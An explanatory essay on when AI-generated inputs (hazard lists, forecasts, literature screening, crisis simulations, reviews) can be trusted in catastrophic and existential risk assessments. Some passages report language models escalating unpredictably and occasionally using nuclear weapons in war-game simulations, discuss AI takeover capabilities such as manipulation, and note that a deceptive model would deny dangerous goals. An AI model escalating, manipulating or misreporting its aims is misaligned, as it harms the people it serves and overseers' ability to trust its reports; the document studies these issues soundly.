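# Using AI Output in Assessments of Catastrophic and Existential Risk: What Makes It Valid

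## How catastrophic risks are assessed and where AI output enters

A catastrophic risk assessment is a structured attempt to identify disasters that could do serious harm across the world and to estimate how likely and how damaging each one would be. Governments, research institutes and AI companies write such assessments for pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, advanced AI and other hazards. Assessors now use AI systems for parts of this work, mostly large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text in reply to a request. A model may list hazards, search the scientific literature, estimate the probability of an event or comment on a finished report. Any such output used in an assessment is an AI-generated input. An assessor needs grounds for relying on one, and those grounds are unusually hard to establish for catastrophic risks.

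### Catastrophic and existential risk

*Global catastrophic risks* (Bostrom and Ćirković) defines a global catastrophic risk as a risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) defines an existential risk as one that threatens human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Such a loss could occur without extinction if, for example, civilisation collapsed and never recovered, or humanity reached technological maturity in a form that was dismal and beyond repair.

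The US Congress chose a narrower definition. In the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2022), existential risk means only the potential for human extinction, so a permanent collapse with survivors would be existential for Bostrom but only catastrophic in American law. Philosophers have not settled on a definition either. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys a range of possible definitions and finds the notion not completely clear. If an analyst asks a language model for "the probability of existential catastrophe this century" without defining the term, nobody can tell afterwards which event the number refers to.

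### Three questions

Most quantitative assessments follow a scheme that two risk analysts set out 45 years ago. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, broke the subject into three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The answers form a table with one row per scenario, and each row holds a description *s*, a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*. Kaplan and Garrick identified the risk *R* with the whole table:

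R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common shorthand "probability times consequence" because it leaves out what a decision-maker most needs to see. A hazard that kills 10,000 people every year and a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 of killing a billion both average 10,000 deaths a year, but hardly anyone would plan for them in the same way. Kaplan and Garrick preferred a risk curve, which shows the probability of *at least* each level of harm. To draw it, the analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and adds up their probabilities, starting with the worst.

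Kaplan and Garrick added a row labelled "other" to such a table and gave it a probability like the rest, in response to the objection that the dangerous scenario is the one nobody thought of. There is always at least one piece of evidence about that row, which is that nothing in it has happened yet.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission still officially defines risk by the three questions, according to its *Probabilistic risk analysis* page. The questions are also recognisable in the US Code, which requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report on global catastrophic and existential risk every ten years. The report must include a comprehensive list of threats, separate estimates of likelihood and consequence, and the associated uncertainties.

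An assessor defines the harm and the period, lists scenarios, gathers evidence on each, estimates probabilities and damage, states the uncertainty, and sends the draft to reviewers. The probabilities often come from a risk model, which explicitly links causes to harm and gives a probability or quantity for each step. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) describes the usual calculation, a chain of conditional probabilities. For example, if the yearly chance that a laboratory worker catches a pathogen is 1 in 100, the chance that the infection then escapes the laboratory is 1 in 10, and the chance that an escape spreads worldwide is 1 in 10, the yearly probability of a pandemic starting this way is 1 in 10,000. If one of those estimates is off by a factor of ten, the result is too.

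### The missing record

An insurer can test a flood model against flood records. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe that modellers of catastrophic AI risk cannot test their models this way. The events have not occurred, and the purpose of the models is to help people avoid them.

Other hazards have the same gap to differing degrees. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) is the fullest survey of how people cope with it, and covers 67 published claims about 13 kinds of existential hazard. One reason for the gap is that records are short. If asteroids of a certain size strike the Earth with a probability of 0.004 a year, a century will pass without a strike about two times in three, and an analyst who only counts impacts will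 then estimate the probability as zero. Near misses help, since asteroids that pass close by provide evidence about the ones that hit. A second reason is the "anthropic shadow". No observer can look back on a disaster that would have prevented observers from existing, so survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A third is that nobody can score a forecast of extinction that comes true. The forecasting site Metaculus had to ask users of its market on human extinction to trade "in good faith", because the market can never pay out.

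Assessors have no frequencies for the event itself, so they use a few substitutes. The simplest is a base rate, or an extrapolation from small events to large ones. This works tolerably for asteroids but badly for many other risks. Beard and colleagues cite two groups that used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from influenza research, and their estimates differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

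Causal models are more elaborate. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backwards through "and" and "or" gates to the failures that could cause it. A Bayesian network is similar, but its steps can depend on one another. Some researchers adapt large scientific models, such as climate models, to study extreme outcomes.

The remaining method is expert judgement. Of the sources in the review, 45 per cent relied at least partly on opinion, including every source on AI. These opinions vary widely in quality, from a figure named by a well-known scientist to the results of expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining numerical judgements from experts. In the Delphi technique, for example, panel members give estimates over several rounds and see an anonymous summary of each other's reasons between rounds.

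Beard and colleagues rated each method for rigour, treatment of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and usefulness. Bayesian networks, adapted scientific models and structured elicitation came out best overall, but all three scored Low or Very Low on accessibility because they take skill, time and willing experts. These are informal ratings by three authors and don't directly measure accuracy, which nobody can observe. Still, they largely explain the appeal of AI output, which could reduce the skill, time and expert involvement these methods need, though it may not preserve their rigour.

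Small error rates matter more in assessing catastrophic risks than in ordinary work. Bostrom points out that the chance of a hidden flaw in an analysis can easily exceed the probability that the analyst reports. Suppose an analyst puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the analysis is unsound, in which case the true probability is one in a thousand. The possible flaw then contributes one in a million to the risk, a thousand times the reported figure. In this example, the errors of a tool that was right 999 times in 1,000 would make up nearly all of the risk, though that accuracy would be excellent for most purposes.

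### Are the numbers worth having?

Some critics think such assessments fail for AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. Induction needs a reference class, a set of similar past events, and extinction through AI has none. Deduction needs a reliable theory of the process. Astronomers have one for asteroids, where thousands of small impacts and well-understood physics support an estimate for large ones, but nobody has one for technological progress and its governance. The third way is subjective judgement, which they describe as guesswork in numerical form.

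Their main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent, and a quarter of them put it at 12 per cent or more. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 per cent.

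Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we cannot use forecasters' track records to decide whose estimates of rare risks to believe. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who is identical but never goes below 1 per cent and so overstates any risk smaller than that. If the two forecast different sets of events, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts before the better one could be 95 per cent sure of a higher score under the logarithmic rule, a standard way of scoring probabilities. The number is so high because luck affects the comparison more when the events differ. If both forecast the same events, much of the luck cancels, and a rough calculation lowers the requirement to about a hundred thousand. No human forecaster has a record that long either, so the objection still holds, though it is weaker.

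No direct rebuttal to the essay has become standard, but the case for explicit numbers is old. Kaplan and Garrick distinguished frequency, which people count, from probability, which expresses a state of knowledge, and argued that only probability can be used when data are insufficient. Jackson and colleagues add a more specific benefit, which is that a quantified model shows which step contributes most to the uncertainty and where experts disagree. For example, two people who both call a risk "serious" may find, after putting a number on each step, that they agree on how capable AI systems will become but differ by a factor of fifty on whether humans could keep control.

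The tournament partly supports this reply. Because participants had given numerical forecasts, a follow-up study could trace many of their disagreements to fundamental differences in worldview that go beyond AI. But knowing where people disagree does not show who is right, and it does not justify a government restricting the release of AI models based on a median forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to such forecasts as research or as help for private decision-makers, so the two sides are closer than they look because they are discussing different uses of the same number.

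### Six kinds of AI-generated input

AI output can enter at every step of an assessment, and its forms differ enough to need separate treatment. Most of the examples in the table are illustrations of typical tasks, but the review is a real case.

| Input | Where it enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | What can go wrong | A model proposes chains of events that could halt grain exports from several continents in one year |
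| Search results | Evidence for any of the three questions | A model sorts thousands of abstracts on volcanic eruptions and keeps those that report a date and a magnitude |
| Forecasts | How likely an event is | A model gives the probability that a particular country will test a nuclear weapon before the end of next year |
| Simulated expert estimates | Probabilities and quantities inside a risk model | A model, prompted to answer as a malware analyst, estimates how often one step of a cyberattack succeeds |
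| Scores from AI judges | Evidence about how an AI system behaves | A model labels each of 500 answers from another model as a refusal or as help with a dangerous request |
| Reviews | The draft or finished assessment | Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, had Claude review one of its own risk reports |

Forecasts and simulated expert estimates are both numbers, but forecasts are usually easier to check. A forecast usually concerns a public event with a date, so people can eventually compare it with what happened. A simulated expert estimates a quantity that human specialists would otherwise have estimated, often one that nobody will ever measure.

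### What it means for an input to be valid

Validity is how far the evidence supports a particular use of an output, so the same output can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. Jackson and colleagues make this point about risk models. A model that covers only some of the possible attacks gives a lower bound on the risk. That may be enough to decide which defence to fund first, but it does not justify declaring a system safe. Likewise, an AI-generated list of ways a pandemic could begin might be a good starting point for a workshop but would not prove that the workshop had considered every possibility.

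Psychologists who design tests have long separated three kinds of validity, and the distinctions carry over well.

Content validity is the extent to which an input covers everything relevant. For a list of scenarios, this is almost all that matters, and an assessor can check it, imperfectly, by comparing the list with others that specialists drew up independently.

Criterion validity is agreement with known answers, or ground truth. An assessor can test an AI search by running it on papers that experts have already sorted by hand and counting the relevant ones it missed. Where the real target has no known answer, the assessor can only use a proxy task, which has known answers and stands in for the target. For example, forecasts of next year's elections can serve as a proxy for forecasts of next century's disasters, though how good a proxy they are is disputed.

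Construct validity, the hardest kind to establish, is the extent to which an input measures what it is supposed to measure. A high score on a test of "ability to assist with biological weapons" may reflect that ability or a good memory for textbook facts. An AI judge could agree with human graders on every answer, and so have perfect criterion validity as a grader, even if the test measured the wrong thing.

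Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives each of 50 events a 10 per cent chance and about 5 happen, it is well calibrated at that level. If 15 happen, its estimates were too low, because 30 per cent of the events occurred. Forecasting skill also requires distinguishing more likely events from less likely ones. A forecaster who gives every event the average rate will be well calibrated but will not make this distinction.

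The same check reveals almost nothing about forecasts of rare events. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to each of 200 independent events, and none of them happens. The chance of that outcome is 82 per cent if the model is right, 98 per cent if the true probability is 1 in 10,000, and 13 per cent if it is 1 in 100. The result therefore cannot establish the true probability even to the nearest power of ten.

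### Whether the assessor is part of the risk

How much checking an AI-generated input needs also depends on how the AI system is related to the hazard. A language model that estimates the probability of an ice sheet collapsing may lack relevant knowledge, repeat a bias in the papers it was trained on, or give a badly overconfident estimate, but it does not affect the ice. The remedies are the same as for human experts. Beard and colleagues describe a study of future sea-level rise that tested the stability of experts' judgements by asking them the same question two years apart, without letting them look up their first answers. An assessor can run the same kind of test on a model in an afternoon. Stable answers may still be wrong, so the assessor also needs to compare them with physical simulations and with measurements newer than the model's training data.

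*Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) is a human-made assessment in which the hazard is AI itself. Baum took from earlier theory seven characteristics that an AI system might need to seize control of the world with catastrophic results, including strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking and dangerous goals. He compared these with what researchers had observed in language models and judged that the models of the time fell well short. That judgment does not carry over to the much more capable systems built since.

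If a language model had supplied the evidence for that comparison, a harmless model would report that it had no dangerous goals, but so would a dangerous model skilled at manipulation. The answer therefore does little to distinguish them. The evidence can also be unreliable without any intent to deceive. Jackson and colleagues use the term "epistemic circularity" for cases where the tool used to make an estimate comes from the same architectures as the system being assessed. A blind spot common to both would go unnoticed, and repeating the question would not reveal it. The assessor needs evidence that neither the model nor related models produced, such as incident records or tests that people designed and scored themselves.

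A hazard's name does not always show whether AI contributes to the risk. An engineered pandemic is a biological hazard, but if an attacker could use a language model to help cause one, then a language model that estimates the risk is partly assessing the risk from models like itself.

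## AI-generated hazard lists and scenarios

Assessors start by asking what can go wrong. For almost any system, a language model can generate answers within minutes, either as a list of hazards, which are sources of harm such as a leaking chemical tank, or as full scenarios. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, define scenario building as laying out the causal steps that link a hazard to a harm. They treat estimating the likelihood and severity of each step as a separate task, which some assessors also give to language models.

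The quickest approach is to describe the system to an AI model and ask for its hazards. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, such requests do not suit safety engineering, partly because the answers often lack a consistent structure. An engineer can instead take the model through an established method, which fixes the questions in advance. A fault tree works backwards from the disaster, while failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works forwards from individual failures. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) explains that in FMEA the analyst considers how each component could fail and predicts the effect. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) examines a process, typically a chemical plant, by applying guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to each flow, temperature and pressure.

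### STPA with a language model

Many of the experiments with language models have used Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). STPA assumes that most accidents in complex systems come from unsafe interactions between parts that each work as designed. The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could cause them, then draws a control structure, which shows who or what gives commands (called control actions) to what. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) defines an unsafe control action as one that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment.

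The analyst checks every control action for four problems. One control action might be the request for a human audit that the software around an AI agent should send whenever the agent proposes something suspicious.

- The software never makes the request.
- It makes the request, but the auditor wrongly approves a malicious proposal.
- It makes the request after the agent has already acted.
- It keeps the request open for so long that other work backs up.

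*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses a model to analyse a system's hazards. The model receives a written description of the system and a set of rules for good analysis, and writes the losses, hazards and control structure in its own words. Ordinary software then creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and problem type. With four problem types, three controllers with five control actions each would give 60 slots. The model must fill each slot with an unsafe control action or a reason why none applies, then write a safety constraint for each unsafe action. The tool automatically checks for faults such as vague wording and unverified safety standards. In tests with models from five companies, it produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

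The analyst deletes impossible entries, merges duplicates, adds what is missing and decides which constraints should change the design. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) recommends a similar division of labour and reports that models were effective at exploring problems systematically when they followed a checklist.

The slots cover every control action in the control structure, but the model wrote that structure, so the analysis may still be incomplete. If the model omitted a maintenance contractor who can switch off an alarm, none of the contractor's actions would get a slot.

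### Comparisons with human experts

The early results were mixed. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites Diemert and Weber (2023), who found useful information in 64 per cent of a model's hazard analysis responses, and Charalampidou and colleagues (2024), who found that about half of the unsafe control actions from ChatGPT-4 needed expert correction. In *Safety analysis in the era of large language models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied STPA with ChatGPT to automatic emergency brakes and electricity demand management. They judged that ChatGPT might be inadequate without human intervention but could outperform human experts if engineers designed the collaboration carefully. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini work alone. Both failed to build on their own earlier answers, which is a serious fault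 in STPA because each step depends on the previous one.

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had four models, each working alone, write HAZOP worksheets from the same drawing of a plant's pipes and instruments, then compared these with a worksheet by experts. All four models scored above 86 per cent for similarity to the expert worksheet, but only 19 to 37 per cent of their scenarios were valid. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, 34.3 per worksheet, of which about 7 to 13 would be valid at those rates. A high similarity score is therefore poor evidence that a worksheet's content is right.

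Those models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, but newer ones have trouble too. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 cases that certified engineers had analysed in real car projects, and tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 of them. The models were told the malfunction, which was unintended drive force in every case, and had to work out what it would lead to in a given traffic situation. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored between 0.68 and 1.00 for identifying the people at risk, but at most 0.20 for describing the chain of events.

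The models' main fault was leaving out context. In one case the engineers described a car that surged on a downhill road and hit a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model described a straight road and left out the distance. The scenario printed by Wu and colleagues gives the distance but does not mention a slope, so the low scores may partly reflect details that the models never received. Another language model did the scoring, but its scores agreed well with engineers' scores on a sample of 180 outputs.

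The models also had to assign each case to a risk class. A few hand-written rules did this better than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made one dangerous error more common. Of the hazards that engineers had rated as needing special safety measures, the models rated 41.0 per cent as needing none, up from 14.9 per cent.

The evidence from hazards closer to catastrophe is thinner. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* tested hazard identification, among other skills, on 404 laboratory scenarios and concluded that models remain far from the reliability that safe laboratory work requires. *PrivateAIDelphi* (Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 2025) used AI to help identify nuclear reactor risks, following a procedure modelled on the Delphi technique. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes this work as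 preliminary and cites no accuracy figures from it, so the reactor study is better evidence that the procedure is feasible than that its lists are correct. *From Checklists to Chatbots* covers a narrower nuclear task, the analysis of human error. Expert reviewers found that the models confused concepts from different methods, skipped required steps and did not identify human failures adequately.

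### Impossible scenarios and famous ones

A false scenario can be hard to spot because a model gives it the same fluent detail as a true one. For example, a model might describe a pandemic with realistic laboratories, airports and government responses, but have the virus infect a billion people in four weeks when each case infects three others in a week. Starting from one case, that rate would produce only 81 new cases in the fourth week. Detail can also mislead because each added event makes a story more vivid but can only lower its probability.

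An assessor can catch many impossible scenarios by checking each step separately against physical limits, known rates, and the people or equipment it requires. These checks take expert time, so a long list may save less work than it seems to.

Models also tend to produce familiar hazards. Siddique cites industry reports that model-generated hazards are numerous but often generic. A few well-known stories, such as an escaped laboratory virus or a false alarm that starts a nuclear war, dominate the written record on catastrophic risk. A model trained on that record can easily return ten versions of the same story with different countries and dates. An assessor should therefore count distinct causal routes rather than entries in the list.

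One remedy is to structure the search instead of asking for examples. Jackson and colleagues' framework for AI hazards divides a system into its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, the actions it can take and the areas of life it could affect. The analyst examines each part and how the parts interact, and considers what could happen both if the system is competent and if it is not. This can lead to combinations that nobody has written a story about, but it will still miss hazards outside the categories.

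### Crisis simulations

A model can also generate scenarios by acting them out. In a crisis simulation, models play governments or their advisers and choose actions in response to news of events, and the analyst records whether the crisis escalates. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had models run eight fictional nations. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The experiment had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have done the same.

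*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared the decisions of 214 national security experts, working in teams on a fictional crisis between the United States and China, with decisions from models simulating those teams. The decisions agreed considerably at a general level but differed significantly on individual actions, and the models could be more aggressive. When the models simulated the discussion within a team, the simulated players agreed with one another far too readily. Describing these players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the outcome.

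These results give little support for using such simulations to estimate the probability of escalation. If 10 of 100 simulated crises end in a nuclear strike, the 10 per cent describes how one model responds to one scenario and one prompt. To get a yearly probability of nuclear war, an analyst would also have to know how often such crises occur and whether real leaders would act as the model did. The finding about pacifists and sociopaths is a particular problem, because the outcome of a real crisis may depend on who is in office. Even close agreement with human players would not show that the model acts as real leaders would, since the players know that it is a game.

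The models in both experiments are several generations old, and newer ones may behave differently, so an analyst would need to repeat the comparison with the model they are using. Simulations are easier to justify as a source of scenarios. If one run escalates because a government mistakes an evacuation for preparations to attack, planners can study that misunderstanding without knowing how probable it is.

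### Why completeness is hard to test

None of the figures above measures the share of real hazards that a model missed, because that would require a complete list of hazards to compare against. Siddique points out that nobody can verify before a system is in use that an analysis has found every failure that could cause harm. Some failures are discovered only through incidents, often years later, and companies tend to keep their incident records private. Assessors of catastrophic risk cannot wait for an incident to reveal a missed hazard, because they are trying to prevent that incident.

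The expert list used as the answer key may itself have gaps. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models completed STPA tasks with high accuracy in tests on real analyses by engineers and researchers. But when a human analysis is the answer key, a hazard that both the engineers and the model missed does not lower the score, and a real hazard that only the model found may count as an error.

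Ecologists have a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same calculation, called capture-recapture, can estimate how many hazards two lists have missed. Suppose a team lists 40 hazards, a model lists 50, and 25 appear on both lists. The model found 25 of the team's 40, or 62.5 per cent. If it found the same share of all hazards, its 50 are 62.5 per cent of the total:

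estimated total = 40 × 50 / 25 = 80

Together the lists contain 40 + 50 − 25 = 65 different hazards, so about 15 remain unseen.

The calculation assumes that a hazard on the team's list is no more likely than any other to appear on the model's. That fails if the team and the model have both learned from the same literature. Suppose there are really 250 hazards, of which 62 are well documented and 188 are obscure. The team finds 35 documented hazards and 5 obscure ones, and the model finds 44 and 6. If each draws at random within the two groups, the expected overlap is

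(35 × 44 / 62) + (5 × 6 / 188) ≈ 24.8 + 0.2 = 25

The assessor sees the same numbers as before and again estimates 80 hazards, although the true total is 250. The two lists miss 185 hazards, not the 15 that the estimate implies. They overlap heavily because both concentrate on documented hazards, and the assessor mistakes the overlap for evidence that few others exist.

Errors in the lists can also distort the estimate. If 15 of the model's 50 hazards are impossible and none of those is on the team's list, removing them lowers the estimate from 80 to 40 × 35 / 25 = 56. Missed matches also make the estimate too high. If the assessor notices only 16 of the 25 shared hazards because the lists word them differently, the estimate rises from 80 to 125. Automatic comparisons can miss matches for the same reason. When Tetteh and colleagues compared lists from different models, matching by shared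 words found 43 to 61 percentage points less agreement on most kinds of item than matching by meaning.

An assessor should remove impossible entries and match the rest by hand before estimating how many hazards both lists missed. If the two lists share sources, the estimate is best read as a rough minimum. A high estimate is a good reason to keep looking, but a low one is weak evidence that the search is complete.

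### Using a model to prompt analysts

Even a list that is mostly wrong can be useful if it contains one real hazard that the team had overlooked. The danger is that the team will stop thinking beyond the list. Siddique argues that people who start from a model's analysis adopt its view of what counts as a hazard, spend most of their time checking its entries and doubt their own ideas when the model did not have them. He has a simple mathematical model of the effect. Suppose an analyst working alone finds 85 per cent of hazards and a language model finds 65 per cent. If the analyst only reviews the language model's list and retains a fraction *r* of the normal ability to find what is missing, the expected share found is

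0.65 + 0.35 × 0.85 × *r*

Siddique's illustrative assumptions put *r* at about 0.1, which gives 68 per cent, well below what the analyst would have found alone. But the conclusion depends on *r*, which he did not measure. The two approaches do equally well when *r* is about 0.67, so on these figures, starting from the model's list does harm only if the analyst loses more than a third of that ability as a result. Experiments with working safety engineers could measure *r*.

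If the analyst finishes a list before asking the model for additions, the result depends much less on that unknown, because the analyst has already found 85 per cent and the model can only add to it. Under Siddique's assumptions about how many good suggestions the model makes and how many of them the analyst accepts, the total rises to about 90 per cent. The benefit could be smaller in practice, and it disappears if managers give the analyst less time for the first list because the tool is faster.

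The model should also write its list before it sees the team's. Otherwise it may follow the team's way of dividing up the problem, and the overlap between the lists would no longer be usable in a capture-recapture estimate.

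## Searching literature and records for evidence of rare events

Once an assessor has a list of scenarios, each one needs evidence, which may come from published studies, accident reports or logs of what AI systems have done. There is usually far more of this than people can read, so the assessor may have a model flag some records and have people read only those, which makes the search a classification problem.

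### Recall, specificity and precision

Recall is the share of true cases that the model flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Precision is the share of flagged records that are true cases.

Suppose 10,000 laboratory accident reports include 10 in which an infection spread beyond the building. A model with 90 per cent recall and 95 per cent specificity would flag 9 of the 10 and about 500 of the other 9,990 reports. Precision would be 9/509, or less than 2 per cent. Precision depends on how common the cases are as well as on the model, so it is nearly always low for rare events.

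Low precision creates extra work, but staff can read the 509 flagged reports and discard the false alarms. The tenth case, which the program missed, is a worse problem because it is among some 9,500 reports that nobody will open. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this failure, because a program that flagged nothing would sort 99.9 per cent of these reports correctly.

If the question is whether a certain kind of accident has ever happened, one record can change the answer from no to yes, so missing a study matters more than it would if hundreds of others addressed the same question. A search that finds nothing is therefore strong evidence only if its recall is high. Suppose the assessor initially sees a 20 per cent chance that the records contain one such accident. If a search with 90 per cent recall finds nothing, that chance falls to about 2 per cent. With 50 per cent recall, it falls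 only to 11 per cent.

### TERRA

Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge used this method on the catastrophic risk literature before language models were widely used. *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning* (Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues, 2020) describes their project, The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA). They searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for phrases such as "human extinction" and "global catastrophe". Volunteers then read the titles and abstracts in random order and marked each publication relevant or irrelevant. By the end of August 2018, 51 people had assessed 10,001 publications.

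The team trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, on 80 per cent of the labelled publications that had abstracts, and tested it on the other 20 per cent. The network used the first 200 words of each abstract to estimate the probability that the publication was relevant. The team tried three minimum probabilities for flagging a publication and applied each to 2,758 publications that nobody had yet assessed.

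| Setting | Recall on test set | Precision on test set | Publications flagged | Estimated relevant among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High recall | 96% | 24% | 1,258 | 305 |
| Medium recall | 75% | 33% | 696 | 233 |
| Low recall | 50% | 50% | 243 | 122 |

At the high-recall setting, people would have to read 46 per cent of the new publications and would miss about 4 per cent of the relevant ones. That assumes the network does as well on new publications as it did on the test set, which the table gives some reason to doubt. If 305 relevant publications are 96 per cent of the total, the total is about 318, but if 122 are half of it, the total is 244, and these cannot both be right. CSER's *Machine Learning*, a page on the TERRA website, warns that the model is unlikely to perform exactly as well on new publications.

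The labels are also uncertain. Shackelford and colleagues found that for every volunteer who called a publication relevant, about one other called it irrelevant. Average agreement on such publications was 56 per cent. So 96 per cent recall means that the network found nearly everything people had labelled relevant, although those people often disagreed about what was relevant.

More importantly, the figure covers only publications that reached the network. Scopus omits many books, including Martin Rees's *Our Final Century*, a well-known popular book on the subject, and the network could not classify publications without abstracts. If the keyword search had found 80 per cent of the relevant literature, for example, the recall of the whole process would have been 0.80 × 0.96, or about 77 per cent.

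TERRA's rules also deliberately excluded geological evidence of past asteroid impacts, though they admitted studies of the probability that an asteroid could kill everyone. An assessor needs the geological evidence to estimate how often asteroids strike. TERRA is therefore a poor source of base rates, though it is a reasonable place to look for what researchers have written about existential risk.

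CSER's *Key concepts*, an undated guide to the project, mentions some evidence that language models could improve both precision and recall, but suggests it may be too soon to adopt them for this purpose.

### Language models as screeners

An assessor can write the inclusion rules into a language model's prompt instead of training it on labelled abstracts. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a model's choices with those in a finished systematic review, which aims to find and assess every study on a question.

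Results vary widely with the prompt. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* tested 515 prompts on older Llama and Mistral models against four published reviews. Over 12,360 runs, average recall was 83.6 per cent, so the models missed about one relevant study in six, and average specificity was only 36.6 per cent. The prompts that did best on F1, a common score that combines precision and recall, would have cut the reading by more than a third, but their recall was 72.2 per cent, well below the overall average. Someone who picks a prompt by its F1 score may therefore miss more cases.

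A better model can have lower recall. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of two OpenAI models on two reviews.

| Model | Review | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | First | 90.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-4 | First | 80.6% | 99.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | Second | 95.8% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4 | Second | 87.5% | 85.5% |

GPT-4, the stronger model, raised far fewer false alarms than GPT-3.5 but missed about twice as many relevant studies in the first review and three times as many in the second. Most people would probably choose GPT-4 for ordinary literature searches. An assessor looking for a single decisive case might prefer GPT-3.5 for the first review, but in the second, GPT-3.5 flagged nearly everything and would have saved little work.

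Some results are much better. The same paper cites a test in which models achieved 100 per cent recall with specificity between 85.6 and 93 per cent. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* refined its prompts to favour recall and tested three models on five reviews. Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash found between 90 and 100 per cent of eligible studies from titles and abstracts, while Qwen 2.5 found between 77 and 89 per cent. Qwen also saved the most reading, and saving more reading usually means missing more eligible studies.

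These figures are based on few cases. The five reviews had between 20 and 70 eligible studies each, so in the smallest a single missed study lowers recall by five percentage points. The models are also old. *Efficacy of Large Language Models for Screening of Systematic Reviews* (Shin, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its first stage covered only 165 articles on infections after joint replacement. Even a perfect score on a set that small would be weak evidence about a search through millions of accident reports, which may not describe the crucial event in standard terms or mention it in the summary.

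A model can also get references wrong, and if it lists sources from memory, it may invent a paper. This matters a great deal for rare events, because one invented accident can double the count. An assessor can largely prevent this by having the model choose only from records in a database, each with its own identifier.

The model may still misdescribe a real paper. For example, a study might put the chance of a certain eruption at 1 in 500 per century, and the model might give it as 1 in 500 per year, about a hundred times too high. Someone has to open the paper and compare the number, unit and period with what the model wrote, because checking that the paper exists would not catch this error.

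### Anthropic's search of contractor conversations

Companies also search their own records for signs that something dangerous has already happened. Anthropic runs filters that stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which describes the company's August 2026 risk report, these filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging of suspicious traffic, so Anthropic had to search the raw transcripts.

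Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the human users had written and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers out of a model. Staff read the remaining 62, along with a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations whose content might have both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

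The weak point is the red-teaming group. Anthropic acknowledged in its report that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors that supplied contractors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. That person's dangerous conversations would look like ordinary red-teaming, and staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts.

The search could also have missed conversations because Claude Sonnet 5 read only what people typed, not the replies. It might have passed over an innocent-looking question that got a dangerous answer. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That reason is useful because it does not depend on how many harmful transcripts the model caught.

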